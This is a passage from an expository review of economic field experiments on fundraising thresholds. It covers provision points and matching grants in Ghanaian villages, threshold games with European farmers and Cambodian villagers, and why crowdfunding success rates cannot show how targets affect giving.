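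Before donating, each person drew a colored token that determined how much the researchers would add, from nothing to twice the donation. In the last two rounds, a provision point with a refund also applied to everyone. The target was 750 cedis in three villages and 1,000 in the fourth, when a cedi was worth about 69 US cents.

| Round | Usual payment, in cedis | Average donation, in cedis | Donation as a share of usual payment | Provision point |
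|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 38% | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 23% | No |
| 3 | 2 | 0.44 | 22% | No |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 24% | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | 1.16 | 19% | Yes |

Matching grants of one and a half or two times the donation raised the average donation by about 0.10 cedis. Walker estimated that the provision point raised the average donation by 0.22 to 0.33 cedis and concluded that the provision point was two to three times as effective as matching.

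The evidence for matching is much stronger, because people drew their tokens at random in every round, whereas everyone first faced the provision point in the same round that the payment doubled. To separate the two effects, Walker used people who had missed a round and collected extra cash later, but these people may have differed from the others. Donations had hardly risen when the payment doubled earlier, between rounds 1 and 2, which supports Walker's conclusion. But people gave about the same share of their payment with the provision point as in the two rounds before it.

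In the last two rounds, people also saw how much their village had already raised. This is similar to announcing seed money, so some of the increase may have come from seeing that progress.

All four villages reached their targets after the researchers added payments that nobody had collected. But Walker had based the targets partly on the first three rounds of donations, so they were probably within reach. One village then found that its money would build only a small public toilet, and built a kindergarten instead.

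### Threshold games with people who manage shared resources

Other researchers have run threshold games in the field with farmers, foresters and fishers, who often depend on their neighbors to maintain a shared resource. Unlike donors in real fundraising, the participants make decisions about money or goods that the researchers assign to them, under rules the researchers set.

Nainggolan, Oude Lansink and colleagues studied 141 farmers and foresters in Greece and Italy in *Collective agreements and social norms in impure public goods provision*. Groups of 8 to 12 played ten rounds. Each person had 50 imaginary tons of crop or wood residue to divide between a municipality, which paid €100 a ton, and a biorefinery, which needed at least 30% of the group's total. If the group met this threshold, each ton sent to the biorefinery had an even chance of earning €350 or losing €50, and everyone also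 shared an additional return. If it didn't, each ton sent there lost €100.

After five rounds, some groups began voting on a minimum contribution. The median vote became the group's nonbinding agreement, and average contributions rose from 59.5% to 66.3% of what people had. In other groups, the biorefinery suggested a minimum of 15 tons each, just enough to reach the threshold, and contributions rose only from 59.8% to 61.2%.

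The increase after voting was statistically significant, but the evidence that voting works better than a suggested minimum is weaker. The difference between the increases was significant in only one of two regressions, and only at the 10% level.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how agreements help groups that struggle to reach the threshold. People were already giving about 30 tons on average, twice an equal share of the threshold. Once a group had reached the threshold, a ton sent to the biorefinery earned an average of €150, before counting the shared return. Someone who cared only about average earnings would have sent everything there, so holding back may have reflected caution more than free-riding. Nainggolan and colleagues use "success rate" to mean the share of resources that people contributed, not how often groups reached the threshold.

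*Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games* (Schuch, Nhim and Richter, 2025) tested in Cambodia whether people cooperate more to achieve something good than to avoid something bad. Villagers played once in groups of three, with six 1,000-riel notes each and no refund. If the group contributed at least 9 of its 18 notes, each member received another six. The payoff rules were the same for everyone, but half of the participants heard that they would get this money if at least 9 notes went into the group's envelopes, while the others heard that they would get it if no more than 9 went into members' private envelopes.

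| | Achieve a good | Avoid a bad |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, in notes | 3.41 | 2.91 |
| Average expected contribution from both partners together | 5.44 | 6.99 |
| Participants whose group reached the threshold | 80% | 57% |

An equal share was 3 notes, so a difference of half a note moved the average from just below the threshold to above it. Schuch and colleagues argue that people in the second version expected too much of their partners and didn't give enough to make up for it.

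The evidence about expectations may partly reflect how the researchers asked about them. In the first version, people guessed how many notes their two partners would contribute in total. In the second, they guessed how many their partners would keep in total. The most common answer in both was three, which is an equal share for one person. If some people answered for one partner instead of two, they would look too pessimistic in the first version and too optimistic in the second. The difference in contributions doesn't depend on these answers, and it is large enough to suggest that an organizer's wording can affect whether a group succeeds.

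### What crowdfunding success rates can't show

Crowdfunding sites have records of many real campaigns, but comparing how often low and high targets succeed doesn't reliably show how targets affect giving, because organizers choose their own targets. Suppose two campaigns would each raise $5,000 whatever their targets were. If one organizer asks for $4,000 and the other asks for $6,000, only the first campaign succeeds. The lower target appears to have worked better, although it had no effect on what anybody gave.

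Differences between projects can also hide a real effect of the target. An organizer with a popular project and thousands of followers may set a high target and still reach it, while a beginner fails to raise a small sum. High targets could then look harmless even if each organizer would have done better with a lower target. Researchers can compare projects of the same type and size, but they can't easily observe what an organizer knows about likely donors.

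The same problem affects comparisons between campaigns that promise refunds and campaigns that keep whatever they raise. As with refund bonuses, organizers who are confident of success risk less by promising refunds, so their campaigns might succeed more often even if donors ignored the promise.

A cluster of campaigns that finish just above their targets would be more suggestive, since donors may have stepped in to close the gap. But an organizer who is $100 short could also ask a relative to pledge the money, or secretly pay it themselves.

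An organizer with several similar projects could measure the effect of a threshold by assigning targets at random and comparing how much people give and how often they reach the target. Projects with lower targets would have to go ahead once donations reached them, so someone else would have to cover the rest of the cost. If donors knew about that money, it could influence them as the seed money did in Florida.
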